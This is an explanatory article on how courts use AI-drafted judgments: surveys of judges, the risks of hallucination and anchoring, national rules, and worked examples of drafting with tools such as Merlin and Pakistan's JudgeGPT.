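# AI-drafted court judgments: how judges review them, test their reasoning and decide for themselves

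## How judgments are written and how AI drafts came in

A judgment is the document in which a court decides a case and gives its reasons. Judges have long had help writing judgments. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of that help has come from large language models, the software behind such chatbots. Judges use them to summarize case papers, edit text and write out reasons. In a few settings, decision-makers also use them to propose who should win. An AI draft is text that a model has produced for all or part of a judgment and that no judge has yet adopted.

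Courts differ on whether to allow such drafts. Tribuna de Minas reported that a 2025 rule lets Brazilian judges work from them, provided they review the text and remain fully responsible for it. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes guidelines in Quebec that bar judges from having AI draft their reasons. Which approach seems sensible depends largely on what one thinks a judgment is for.

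### The parts of a judgment and the point of giving reasons

Forms vary between countries and courts, but a fully reasoned judgment usually has five parts. Suppose a tenant sues her former landlord for a $2,000 deposit, which he kept after repainting the flat. In the first part, the judge finds the facts, including how long the tenant lived there, what state the walls were in, and whom to believe where the two accounts conflict. The judge may base these findings only on the record, meaning the filings, evidence and transcripts that a court may consider. The second part identifies the issue, here whether faded paint counts as damage or ordinary wear. The third sets out the applicable law, from statutes and from precedent (earlier decisions that bind or guide a court in a later case). In the fourth, the judge applies the law to the facts, and might conclude that fading after six years of sunlight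 is ordinary wear, so the landlord had no right to keep the money. The fifth is the order, which requires the landlord to pay $2,000 within 14 days.

The tenant needs only the order to collect the money, and the reasons are for other readers. The landlord can find out why he lost and whether the judge dealt with his best point. An appeal court can see which facts the judge found and which rule she applied, without which it could hardly tell whether she went wrong. Where courts follow precedent, later judges get their rule from the reasons, since an order to pay $2,000 gives no guidance on anyone else's deposit. Reasons matter more in some cases than in others. A default judgment, which a court gives because the defendant did not respond to the claim, may need very little explanation, while a supreme court ruling on an unclear statute consists almost entirely of reasons.

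Writing reasons can also help the judge test her own decision. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when the result seemed right after the hearing but the argument for it failed on paper. A model will produce a tidy argument for that result anyway. If writing is part of how a judge discovers that she is wrong, she loses that check when a model writes the draft, and comparing the finished texts would not reveal the loss.

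### Text from other hands

Judges do not write everything they sign. In the United States, a law clerk, a lawyer on the judge's staff, researches the case and often writes the draft. Lawyers for the parties submit proposed orders, and a busy trial judge may sign one with few changes, though appeal courts have criticised wholesale copying. Courts also keep templates for routine rulings. The objection that an AI draft is not in the judge's own words would therefore also apply to a large part of ordinary practice.

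The better objections concern the drafter. A judge can ask her clerk why the memo leaves out the second witness, or whether he read the whole transcript, and he can answer because he remembers doing the work. He can also lose his job over a bad draft. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a US federal judge in whose chambers citing nonexistent law is grounds for dismissal. When a party's lawyer writes the draft, the bias is open and the opponent can object. A model will generate an answer to the questions a judge would ask her clerk, but that answer is not a reliable account of how the draft was produced.

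When a human drafter hasn't researched a point well, the writing often becomes vague, and an experienced reader slows down there. AI drafts read about equally smoothly whether the law in them is right or invented, so readers mostly lose that cue.

The remaining difference is the time it takes to produce a draft. A Washington state judge quoted in Law360 Pulse's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* says she used to see one or two motions from a litigant without a lawyer, but such a litigant can now file ten in 20 minutes. She was talking about filings, but AI speeds up drafting inside the court too. A model takes minutes to write a draft that would have taken a clerk days, while reading it properly takes as long as it ever did. The work shifts from writing to checking, which is easier to skip because an unchecked judgment still looks finished.

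### What can go wrong, and the words for it

A large language model (LLM) is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to generate text in response to instructions. It writes its answer piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to come next. The instructions can be for simple tasks. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that a judge in South Africa had ChatGPT reconcile car payments while the judiciary's AI policy was still a draft.

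That procedure does not by itself establish that a case exists, so a draft can contain hallucinations, which are generated cases, quotations, facts or other content with no basis in any source. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a clerk who finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Of the 11 cases in the AI version, 10 were fake. Another respondent had heard from a colleague about an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. This is arguably worse, because searching a legal database won't reveal that a witness was invented. Judges also find hallucinations in lawyers' and litigants' papers. In an October 2026 survey of 360 South Korean judges, 196 had seen nonexistent precedents cited in court cases (*About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents*, The Korea Times, 2026).

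Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The software first finds passages in a chosen collection, and the model then writes from them. If a judge enters a question about deposits, for example, the model works from actual deposit cases in a legal publisher's database. Wu's Washington Post report of April 2026, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, cites a 2024 Stanford University study in which the legal research tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did better than general-purpose chatbots but still made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since, and the figure is old for this technology. The kind of error probably matters more than the rate. Retrieval makes it less likely that a cited case is imaginary, but a judge who checks only that the case exists will miss a wrong summary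 of what it decided, and Jaitley and colleagues point out that such mistakes are harder to eliminate.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. A judge shows this bias by relying on an AI chronology without opening the transcript, when the same judge would send back a clerk's chronology that lacked page references. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure, framing or answer on a later decision. If a draft gives the tenant $1,200 of her $2,000, the judge may end up near $1,200 even after rejecting the draft's arithmetic.

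People tend to confuse automation bias with anchoring, but the two need different remedies. Careful checking helps against automation bias but much less against anchoring, which can come from any source, including a person, and can persist through a thorough read. One surveyed judge had a similar worry about editing the work of human staff, because the judge might gloss over a nuance that doing the work personally would have revealed. The judge expected AI to multiply that risk.

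### Four uses that go by one name

The phrase "judges are using AI to write judgments" can describe at least four activities, and an argument about one often does not hold for the others.

Summarising the case file is the least controversial use of AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, told Wu that he feeds the filings into a tool and gets back a timeline of the case, which would otherwise take his clerks between half an hour and an hour. He also said that, if asked to resolve an age discrimination case before trial, he would upload all the evidence and have the tool identify statements that appear discriminatory. This goes a little beyond summary, because the tool has to judge which statements appear discriminatory. If it misses a remark in a long deposition, the judge may never learn of it.

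Polishing starts from a text that the judge has finished. Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court in England, uploads his completed judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check them for clarity and consistency, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He finds that the tool isn't always correct but often spots a passage he can make clearer. English judges also use AI to anonymise judgments, a particular need in family law; New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) quotes Birss as saying that the judge writes the judgment in the normal way and then accepts or rejects the suggested changes. Lee reports that Quebec's judges may use AI to correct, revise, rephrase or translate what they have already written, and to find information in a specified set of sources, but must not use it to analyse facts or for legal reasoning.

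Some judges go further and have AI draft the reasons for a result they have chosen. Rodriguez, Samantha Jessner of the Los Angeles County Superior Court and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, all told Wu that they decide first and then have a tool produce a text to edit. Rodriguez does so only in areas of law he knows particularly well. In such a case the judge chooses the order herself. Our landlord reads an explanation that supports it, but this may not be the reasoning that persuaded the judge unless she gave the tool her grounds or checked the text against them. A clerk's draft has the same weakness, though a clerk has usually talked the case over with the judge.

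Proposing the result is the use of AI in court that people tend to fear, and it has the fewest public examples. The clearest is an AI arbitration service launched by the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution outside the courts. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes the service's chief technology officer describing the idea as "to let the AI lead", with a human to review and validate the output. Wu found no suggestion of letting AI tools take over the judge's role, either in the American courts or among the companies selling to them.

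Still, the step from drafting reasons to proposing the result is very small in practice. A judge who uploads the file and instructs the model to write a judgment for the tenant has decided the case herself. If she leaves out "for the tenant", the model has to pick a winner to write the judgment, and she sees its choice before making her own. The software is the same in both cases and the finished document may well be too, so only the instruction and what the judge had already decided would show which of the two happened.

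### How many judges do this

The best figures come from the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, which Northwestern University researchers ran with the New York City Bar Association and published in March 2026. They listed 1,738 active US federal judges, drew a random sample of 502, stratified by type of judge, and emailed them a questionnaire in December 2025. They got 112 replies. Daniel Linna, who led the work with V.S. Subrahmanian, believes it is the first study of federal judges' AI use to use a random sample, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Rodriguez, one of the best-known judicial users of AI, is a co-author, but only the Northwestern team had access to the raw answers.

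Of the judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. LawNext reports that 5.4% used them daily, 17% weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. The remaining 38.4% had never used any of the listed tools. Westlaw's AI research features were the most widely used, with 38.4% of judges using them at least occasionally, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%.

The headline figure gives little information about judgments, however. A separate question about what judges use AI for had 110 respondents, who could choose several uses. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

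| Judge's own use of AI | Judges (of 110) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, emails, articles | 8 | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 3 | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2 | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |

Two judges said that they draft filed documents with AI. Jaitley and colleagues also give a grouped figure of 16.4% for drafting and editing, but it includes letters and emails, so it is not the share of judges who write opinions with AI. It is unclear what the two judges who chose "making decisions" meant. On this question, 51% said that they use no AI in their work, compared with the 38.4% who had never used a listed tool. The figures differ because fifteen judges who reported at least some use of a tool then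 said that they don't use AI, evidently because people differ on what counts as using it.

The 1.8% figure may be too low an estimate of how many chambers produce AI drafts. Drafts often begin with clerks, and the judges were not well placed to report on them. While 45% said that nobody else in their chambers uses AI, a few admitted that they didn't know. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, had to correct court documents containing nonexistent citations and false quotations. Wu reports that they attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern using AI. Neither judge would necessarily have reported using AI for drafting himself. However, chambers often have strict rules about AI drafting. A third of the judges permit or encourage AI use by staff, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy, but one judge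 who encourages it still has a firm rule against using it to generate the content of orders or opinions.

The response rate was 22.3%, which limits all the findings above. The researchers' margin of error, about 9 percentage points either way, accounts for random sampling error and assumes that the judges who answered resemble those who didn't, but nobody knows whether they do. Enthusiasts may have replied out of interest, or users may have stayed silent to avoid admitting it. Without assumptions about the judges who didn't reply, the survey establishes only that 69 of the 502 sampled judges, or 14%, use AI. If all 390 silent judges used it too, the share would be 91%. The true share is surely far from both figures, but the sample alone isn't enough to determine how far. Law360 Pulse's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports another survey, in which every participating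 federal and state judge used generative AI. The wide gap between the two surveys may have more to do with who took part than with how judges behave.

Response rates also varied by type of judge. They were 33.7% for bankruptcy judges, 23.6% for district judges, 18.1% for magistrate judges and 11.8% for appeal judges, of whom six responded. Appeal judges write the reasons that bind other courts, so the survey provides the least evidence about the judgments where the reasons matter most. It also left out state judges, who are the majority in the United States, and it predates some of the current trials, such as the one-year pilot the Los Angeles court announced in March 2026.

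Figures from outside the United States are less precise. In 2023 UNESCO surveyed more than 500 "judicial operators", a wider group than judges, in 96 countries (the survey's size is from ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*). UNESCO (2024) reports that 44% already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, and 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or offered training. The survey is now dated, but it shows that many people in the justice system started using AI before their organisations gave them guidance or training.

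The evidence from England and Wales is mostly about attitudes. The Law Gazette reported that Erin Solovey, Brian Flanagan and Daniel Chen held focus groups in January 2025 that included five Supreme Court justices and five High Court judges. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, judges of the higher courts appeared to want to write their own judgments and did not expect AI to play a substantive part. The judiciary's official position is now "cautious but positive". Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of October 2026, AI is to support judicial decision-making, not replace it.

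Brazil has gone furthest towards building drafting into the courts' own systems. Its National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, gives start years for 157 AI projects in its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), and 128 of them began in 2024 or 2025. The council classes 82 projects as generative, a category that covers texts, summaries and draft decisions. These counts don't show how many Brazilian judgments began as AI drafts, because some projects may serve a whole court and others hardly anyone.

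## Deciding what AI may draft

Before a court uses AI drafts, someone has to decide which cases and which parts of a judgment they may cover. Individual judges make much of that choice, because most of the rules in force are general. The choice depends mainly on how quickly the judge can check the draft, whether an opponent will look for mistakes, how much discretion the decision involves, what the parties stand to lose, and whether anyone can undo a wrong result. These considerations can conflict. For example, a mistake in an undisputed debt case could easily go unnoticed, even though such a case otherwise seems well suited to AI drafting.

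### What makes a case suitable

Sir Colin Birss, who in 2023 became the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT for part of a judgment, used it for a task whose answer he already knew. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes his explanation that he was about to do the task anyway and could recognise an acceptable answer. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) similarly advises judges in England and Wales that AI may be useful for locating material they would recognise as correct, but is a poor way to find new information they can't verify. AI might therefore be safe for drafting a paragraph of patent law for one judge, but not for another who knows the subject less well.

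Checking what a draft contains is also much easier than checking what it leaves out. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) describe asking the model Claude Fable 5 whether a US agency had properly answered public objections to the repeal of its environmental rules. The model searched the 88,800 comments the agency had received and produced a memo with precise citations in 18 minutes. Ho and Martin then examined its search process and found that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. A judge could have confirmed every citation without discovering the gap. A file of four documents doesn't pose this problem, since the judge can read all four.

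English judges must read the underlying documents whatever tool they use, so AI mostly shortens the writing. The time it saves therefore depends on how much of the judge's work is writing. Suppose an undefended debt claim takes ten minutes to read and 20 to write up, and checking an AI draft takes five. The judge saves 15 minutes out of 30. A contract trial might take 40 hours of hearing and reading and ten of writing. If checking the draft takes six hours, the judge saves four hours out of 50, or 8%, and accepts a new source of error. These figures are invented, but it would be surprising if AI saved a larger share of the judge's time on the trial than on the debt claim.

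The losing side provides another check, because it has a strong reason to compare the judgment with the evidence. But many litigants have no lawyer to do this for them. Last year, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the Ninth Circuit, a large US appeal court, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

Mistakes are harder to see when a decision involves discretion. The interest on a loan has one correct figure, but a burglary may have a dozen defensible sentences. If a draft proposes 18 months, the judge has no single right answer to compare it with and can easily anchor on that number. Some lawyers think certain decisions are less discretionary than they look. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture he gave as head of civil justice in England and Wales, cites a French report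 by Le Club des Juristes that treats assessing personal injury compensation as largely mechanical once the software has every relevant recent decision. That seems right for lost earnings but is less obvious for pain, where past awards supply a range but no formula.

Judges most readily point to what is at stake in a case. One UK judge quoted in Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car with sending someone to prison or taking children into care. Another was content for AI to handle extensions of time because a mistake there can be reversed.

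Appeal courts readily correct errors of law, but they generally defer to the trial judge on which witnesses to believe, because the judge saw them testify. If AI had drafted the passage on credibility and the judge had merely approved it, the appeal court would be deferring to an assessment the judge had not made.

### An unpaid loan, a disputed phone call and a prison sentence

A lender sues for $3,000, lent two years ago at 8% simple interest, and the borrower doesn't respond. The judgment has to establish that the borrower received the claim, that the loan exists and that the total is $3,480. A judge can check all this from a few documents and has almost no discretion. A complete AI draft therefore seems reasonable, provided the court looks for defences the borrower might have raised. The lender may have already sold the debt, for example, or the time limit for suing may have passed, and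 a model working from the lender's papers will tend to repeat the lender's version. The judge could work through a fixed list, checking service, time limits, ownership of the debt and interest against the documents herself.

In the next case, a supplier says that a buyer agreed to a higher price over the phone, and the buyer denies it. Nobody else heard the call. AI could draft the chronology, the contract terms, each side's arguments and the law on changing a contract orally, because the judge can verify these parts against the file and both sides' lawyers will notice errors. But she can't check a finding about who is telling the truth without weighing the evidence and making the finding herself. That takes as long as deciding without a draft, so the draft would save her only some typing. The model's reliance on a transcript may matter less, because demeanour is a poorer guide to honesty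 than many people suppose.

Criminal sentencing has safeguards that the debt claim lacks. Both sides normally have lawyers, and the defendant can usually appeal. But the judge has wide discretion, the stakes are high, and someone with a short sentence may have served much of it before the appeal is heard. AI could reasonably draft the parts a judge can check, such as the guideline range, the previous convictions and the days already spent in custody. The judge should decide the length of the sentence and the reasons for it herself.

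One judge in the UK focus groups, however, thought human involvement was a drawback in most minor sentencing decisions, because judges' subjective preferences affect the result. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own language model for sentencing, trained on internal court data, and Ho and Martin put the cost at more than $7 million. A model trained on past sentences might well make new ones more consistent, but it would also reproduce any unfairness that the past sentences share.

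### What judges would keep for themselves

The focus groups reported in *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) are the most detailed source on what senior judges would let AI draft. The researchers held three one-hour discussions with 12 UK judges: five from the Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one circuit judge from the County Court. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter, covers the same discussions and adds some comments that the researchers had previously left out, so the two publications count as one study.

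The judges were most reluctant to give AI the evaluation at the end of a case, when someone has to say which side should win. One described law as practical reasoning and said a judge's job includes noticing when logic leads to a result that looks wrong. Several also thought that losing parties accept defeat more easily after a person has listened to them. One judge could imagine society insisting, on principle, that a human decide whether to remove children from their families, even if AI would do it better.

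They also wanted to keep fact-finding at trial for themselves. A judge who mostly handles such cases called it the main part of the job in the County Court and put it "very much on the human side of the boundary". On appeal, the trial court has usually settled the facts already. One judge said that setting them out again is extremely tedious and saw value in having AI do it. Whether it is sensible to delegate this section of a judgment can therefore depend on the court.

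The judges disagreed about the writing itself. Most of the Supreme Court justices said they write their own judgments, and one insisted that nobody else writes any part of them. Assistants may prepare a chronology, but the justice still goes to the individual documents. Another participant complained that three-quarters of an English judgment consists of facts, statute and argument, and wanted AI to write all of that, leaving the judge to add the decision. A third wanted AI to read the paperwork and offer a short summary with a suggested answer, which would save 10% of that judge's time. A suggested answer is a proposed result, and most rules restrict that use of AI more than any other.

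Supreme Court and Court of Appeal judges also sit in panels, and the participants did not want to delegate their discussions with colleagues to AI. One pointed out that a Supreme Court case may divide the judges three to two, with different reasoning on each side, and asked how anyone could show that an AI answer was better. New High Court judges usually take a substantial pay cut, and *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* reports one participant's fear that people would stop applying if AI took over the interesting part of the work.

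Eleven of the 12 participants sat in the High Court or above and the other was a circuit judge, so support for AI drafting in busy lower courts came largely from people who don't work in them. The discussions took place in early 2025, when several participants had recently seen chatbots invent citations. In one test, a chatbot found the right case but summarised it as deciding the opposite. Better tools might have changed some answers, although probably not the one about children. The researchers also cite a representative survey of Portuguese judges, who were wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks, which suggests that the general attitude isn't limited to Britain.

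### The rules in force

Official rules make a similar distinction. All the regimes below leave the decision to a human, but some address drafting more clearly than others.

| Rules | May AI draft? | Review | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: guidance (2025) and position statement (2026) | Not expressly addressed; AI may be a secondary tool | Judge reads the documents and verifies and approves every output | AI determining the outcome or displacing judicial reasoning |
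| US federal courts: interim guidance (2025) | Unclear, as the text is not public | Independent verification of all AI content | Delegating core judicial functions |
| EU: AI Act | Yes, generally as a high-risk use | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | Replacing the human decision |
| Brazil: Resolution 615 (2025) | Yes | Judge instructs, supervises and finalises | AI deciding on its own; predicting reoffending from personality traits |
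| Colombia: ruling T-323 (2024) | Limited support, such as correcting or summarising text | Judge checks the output and stays responsible | AI replacing the judge's reasoning or assessment of evidence |
| UNESCO: guidelines for courts (not binding) | As an aid | Human oversight | Handing over the decision |
| China: Supreme People's Court opinions (2022) | Yes, courts may build systems for it | Output is for reference only | AI ruling in place of a judge |

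The English position leaves the most to interpretation. The guidance recommends AI for summaries and administrative work and advises against it for legal research and analysis, but judgment drafting is on neither list. Under the position statement, AI must not displace a judge's reasoning. A judge who dictates her grounds and has a tool turn them into prose would seem to comply, but a judge who gives the tool only the result and adopts the reasons it produces probably would not.

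Part of the guidance is also becoming outdated. Its advice against using AI for legal analysis rests on the claim that public chatbots don't produce convincing reasoning. Ho and Martin cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in roughly 75% of comparisons. The questions were common hypotheticals, very different from a real record with missing pages and unreliable witnesses, but unconvincing reasoning no longer seems the right objection. The bigger danger for a judge is an answer that is convincing but wrong. *Generative AI and Courts in the UK*, written about the first version of the guidance, from December 2023, argues that the country needs legally binding rules, not just guidelines.

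Outsiders know the US federal judiciary's interim guidance mainly through its letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, sent after Judges Wingate and Neals issued faulty orders. InternetUA reports that the task force behind the guidance has 24 members, has identified more than 60 issues and may present further work within the next year. State courts make their own rules, and California lets each court ban generative AI from chambers.

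The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU's AI Act include helping judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, requires the final decision to remain a human activity and exempts purely administrative tasks such as anonymising judgments. The high-risk duties should therefore apply to a tool that drafts the reasoning, but not to one that only suggests anonymised wording. Lawmakers have postponed these duties, which include human oversight under Article 14, until 2 December 2027. Vos also notes that EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and that it is unclear whether a machine could ever be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees.

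Brazil's rules deal with drafting most directly. Under Resolution 615, using AI to draft supporting text for a judgment is low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, particularly on how to decide the merits, supervises the work and settles the final version. A system that reaches its own conclusions about how the law applies to the facts is high-risk and needs stronger safeguards. Asking AI to write a judgment in the tenant's favour is therefore different from asking it to write a judgment without saying who wins, a distinction that most of the other rules leave judges to work out. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, note the similarity to the EU's risk-based approach. Isabela Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, served on the working group that prepared the country's rules on generative AI, so she knows the system well but isn't a detached observer.

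Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a Cartagena judge's ruling on a health-care claim for a child with autism. The judge had put questions to ChatGPT while deciding the case and included the answers in his ruling. The Court found no breach of due process because he had reached and justified his decision before using the chatbot. The finding therefore depended on the order of events, and a judge's own account may be the only evidence of that order.

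China's Supreme People's Court has ruled out letting AI decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances, but it also encourages courts to build tools that help write legal documents. Ferrari and colleagues describe a national system that finds similar cases and drafts judgments from them, alongside local experiments with "robojudges". Whether the prohibition has much effect depends on how often judges depart from the drafts.

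### Abstaining or clearing the backlog

A court can also decline to use AI drafts at all, partly to protect public confidence. One participant in the UK focus groups worried that people would suspect judges were "just rubber-stamping a machine's answer". Others feared that junior judges who generate model answers would never learn to criticise them, and that judges who stopped browsing the papers would miss the document that doesn't fit. Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* reports a broader warning from Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales. She argued that if courts buy and evaluate AI mainly as a way to save time, they may put management targets ahead of their constitutional role.

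The opposing case starts with the harm caused by delay. A tenant whose case takes three years goes without her deposit for that time, even if she wins. Ferrari and colleagues mention a backlog of 40 million cases in India's lower courts and describe Brazil's litigation rate as among the highest in the world. They quote an IBM case study in which judges repeatedly wrote almost identical judgments, and report that some systems cut processing time by more than half. IBM sells such systems, so that figure needs independent confirmation. The US trial judge Alan Albright suggests more modestly in *Judges On AI* that AI could organise material for hearings and opinions, leaving judges more time for contested issues.

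Ho and Martin add that a ban would leave judges less able to scrutinise the AI work that litigants file anyway, and wouldn't stop a clerk from using a chatbot on a phone. They propose a secure test environment in which court staff could compare models, starting with public records. This is a good argument for judges learning how the tools behave, but a much weaker one for using them in live judgments, since judges can study a model's mistakes without adopting its drafts.

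The backlog argument also depends on where cases are delayed. One UK judge said that claimants issue about one and a half million small money claims a year and that the vast majority never reach a judge. Faster drafting of judgments would not help with those claims. The judge suggested that AI might resolve many of them, which goes well beyond writing up a human decision.

In his April 2026 lecture, Vos predicted that economics would push routine decisions towards machines, at first only with the parties' agreement. He wanted informed consent, a careful public debate and new legislation before anyone gave up the right to a human decision. He also warned that courts under pressure might not ask whether a type of case was suitable for a machine to decide. Six months later, in its position statement, the English judiciary ruled out AI determining the outcome of any case.

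For drafting alone, the case for AI is strongest where writing takes up much of the judge's time and checking takes little. This is true of repetitive claims with short files, but mostly not of contested trials. A court that lacks a secure tool, or doesn't know how its judges spend their hours, has good reason to wait. One judge in the focus groups proposed an experiment that would randomly give half the judges AI assistance and compare how often the two groups' decisions were appealed. Others thought it could take 500 years to collect enough data. That may be true of the Supreme Court, but a busy debt court could compare error rates much sooner if independent reviewers re-examined a sample of files, instead of waiting for appeals.

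## Producing a draft

A judge has to prepare good instructions to get a usable AI draft. In *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, describes asking a tool to write up the same part of a trial twice. The first draft was 12 pages long, but only two or three were relevant. He then rewrote his instructions and, using the same platform and trial record, got ten pages that impressed him.

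The case challenged a 2021 Texas election law and involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. Rodriguez ran the drafting test only after publishing his own ruling on the claim, and kept that ruling out of the tool's files. He wrote at the time that he did not use AI to draft anything he filed, and would not for the time being. By April 2026 he was telling Wu that he did use AI to draft filings in areas of law he knew well.

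### From the case file to a draft

The judge or her staff produce a draft in five steps. They assemble the record, restrict the sources the model may use, state the issues and any findings already made, generate the text one section at a time, and attach a source to every assertion.

Any gap in the assembled record carries over into the draft. Rodriguez and his staff uploaded about a thousand documents to Merlin, a platform built for lawyers to search large amounts of evidence. The documents included all the trial testimony, the admitted exhibits, the parties' briefs and his earlier orders. Many documents in the federal filing system are only images of pages, which a text search misses, so Merlin converted scans into searchable text. Suppose our landlord's only evidence about the walls is a photographed, handwritten inspection report. If a search misses it, the draft might state that he offered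 no evidence of damage.

Uploading too much is also a problem, because the model may base a finding on an exhibit that the judge excluded at trial. The finding will then cite the exhibit accurately, even though the court isn't allowed to consider it. For confidential papers, Rodriguez advises judges to make sure that the provider doesn't train its model on nonpublic data. His court's IT department vetted Merlin's security before he uploaded anything.

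Restricting the sources makes the model less likely to fill a gap with a repealed statute, another country's rule or an invented case. Merlin worked only from the uploaded documents. This suited the facts but not the law, because the documents included no legal database. The plaintiffs argued that the court should review the election law under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law, and the defendants argued for a more lenient test. The AI draft used strict scrutiny, as the judge had, but he suspected that it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. He decided to ask for findings of fact without legal conclusions. A draft that covers both needs the record for the facts and a current legal database for the law. The parties' briefs are best kept separate from these sources, since they argue about facts and law without establishing them.

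Stating the issues seems to have made most of the difference in this test. Rodriguez's first prompt said he was interested in one provision, which restricted paid canvassing in the presence of a mail-in ballot, and in the objection that it chilled free speech. The tool still discussed other provisions and parties who had already left the case. On standing, a plaintiff's right to bring the claim, it listed general ways for an organisation to qualify without identifying which of these plaintiffs did. Rodriguez's explanation is that lawyers don't name their legal theory every time they question a witness. A canvasser describes how her conversations with voters changed, often in answers that bear on several claims, so the tool had to infer which testimony belonged to which claim.

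In his second prompt he did that work in advance. He named five plaintiffs and the officials they were suing, specified what to call the provision, set out five headings and asked only for facts. The new draft reported that one group had cancelled candidate forums, that a teachers' union had replaced much of its canvassing with texts, letters and phone calls, and that a state official couldn't say how close two people must be for an interaction to count as in person. It also used evidence from organisations other than those five, so someone would still have had to check whether that evidence was relevant to the claim.

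However, the new instructions also revealed the expected answer. He asked for examples of witnesses' confusion about the provision and for conclusions "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech, but not for evidence that canvassers had understood the rule or carried on as before. That is reasonable for a judge who has already decided the point and wants the supporting evidence organized. A judge who used the same prompt before deciding would get one side's case and might mistake it for a summary of the record, which is one reason to decide before drafting. Findings the judge has already made also belong in the prompt. If she disbelieved the landlord about the walls and doesn't mention it, the model may base its analysis on his account.

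Generating one section at a time helps because the software retrieves passages for each request. If it supplies ten passages per request, a single request for the whole judgment has only ten to cover every issue, while five separate requests can draw on up to 50. Rodriguez put all his headings into one prompt, so his test doesn't show how much separate requests would have added. Separate requests can also introduce inconsistencies. For example, the model may describe the paint as fresh in one section and faded in another. To avoid this, the judge can approve the facts first and include them in the request for each later section.

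If a draft cites a source for every assertion, the judge can check it without searching the whole file. In a 5,000-page transcript, the citation has to give the page and line, and Merlin's links opened the cited testimony directly. It is better for the tool to attach each source while writing, or even to choose the passage before writing the sentence, because someone who adds citations afterwards is looking for support for an existing sentence and will usually find a passage that seems close enough.

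A draft with accurate citations can still have gaps, as Ho and Martin found, and another of Rodriguez's comparisons showed one. Merlin took seconds to describe how Texans can vote from their cars, with precise references to several witnesses. By a common estimate, an experienced lawyer or paralegal would need 200 hours to summarise this transcript, at 25 pages an hour, and Rodriguez's staff worked more slowly than that. An intern, whom the judge had asked to use one witness's testimony from one day, wrote a narrower account, which Rodriguez thought would have been more useful as text for an opinion. The intern also noted that the process may take upwards of 45 minutes, a detail missing from the AI version that could matter a great deal in a case about access to voting.

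### JudgeGPT, a system for Pakistan's trial courts

Rodriguez tested one tool on one case. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a far larger test of a different tool. They developed this chatbot, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In 2024 it had 2.26 million pending cases, about 82% of them in the trial courts.

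JudgeGPT uses models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and a library of 128,292 judicial opinions, dating from 1900 to 2024, and 943 statutes. The developers divided each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with a small overlap so that a point near the end of one passage also appears in the next. When a judge types a question, the software turns it into search terms and ranks the passages with BM25, a standard keyword method. BM25 scores a passage higher if it contains the search terms often, especially the rarer ones, and adjusts for the passage's length. The software then sends the model the judge's question and the ten highest-ranked passages, roughly 20 pages of text.

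A fixed instruction, which judges can't see or edit, accompanies every question. It describes the model's job as helping a Pakistani judge with research, summaries, drafting and translation, and includes the words "make sure to only cite cases given to you". Judges can click on a footnote in an answer to read the passage it cites.

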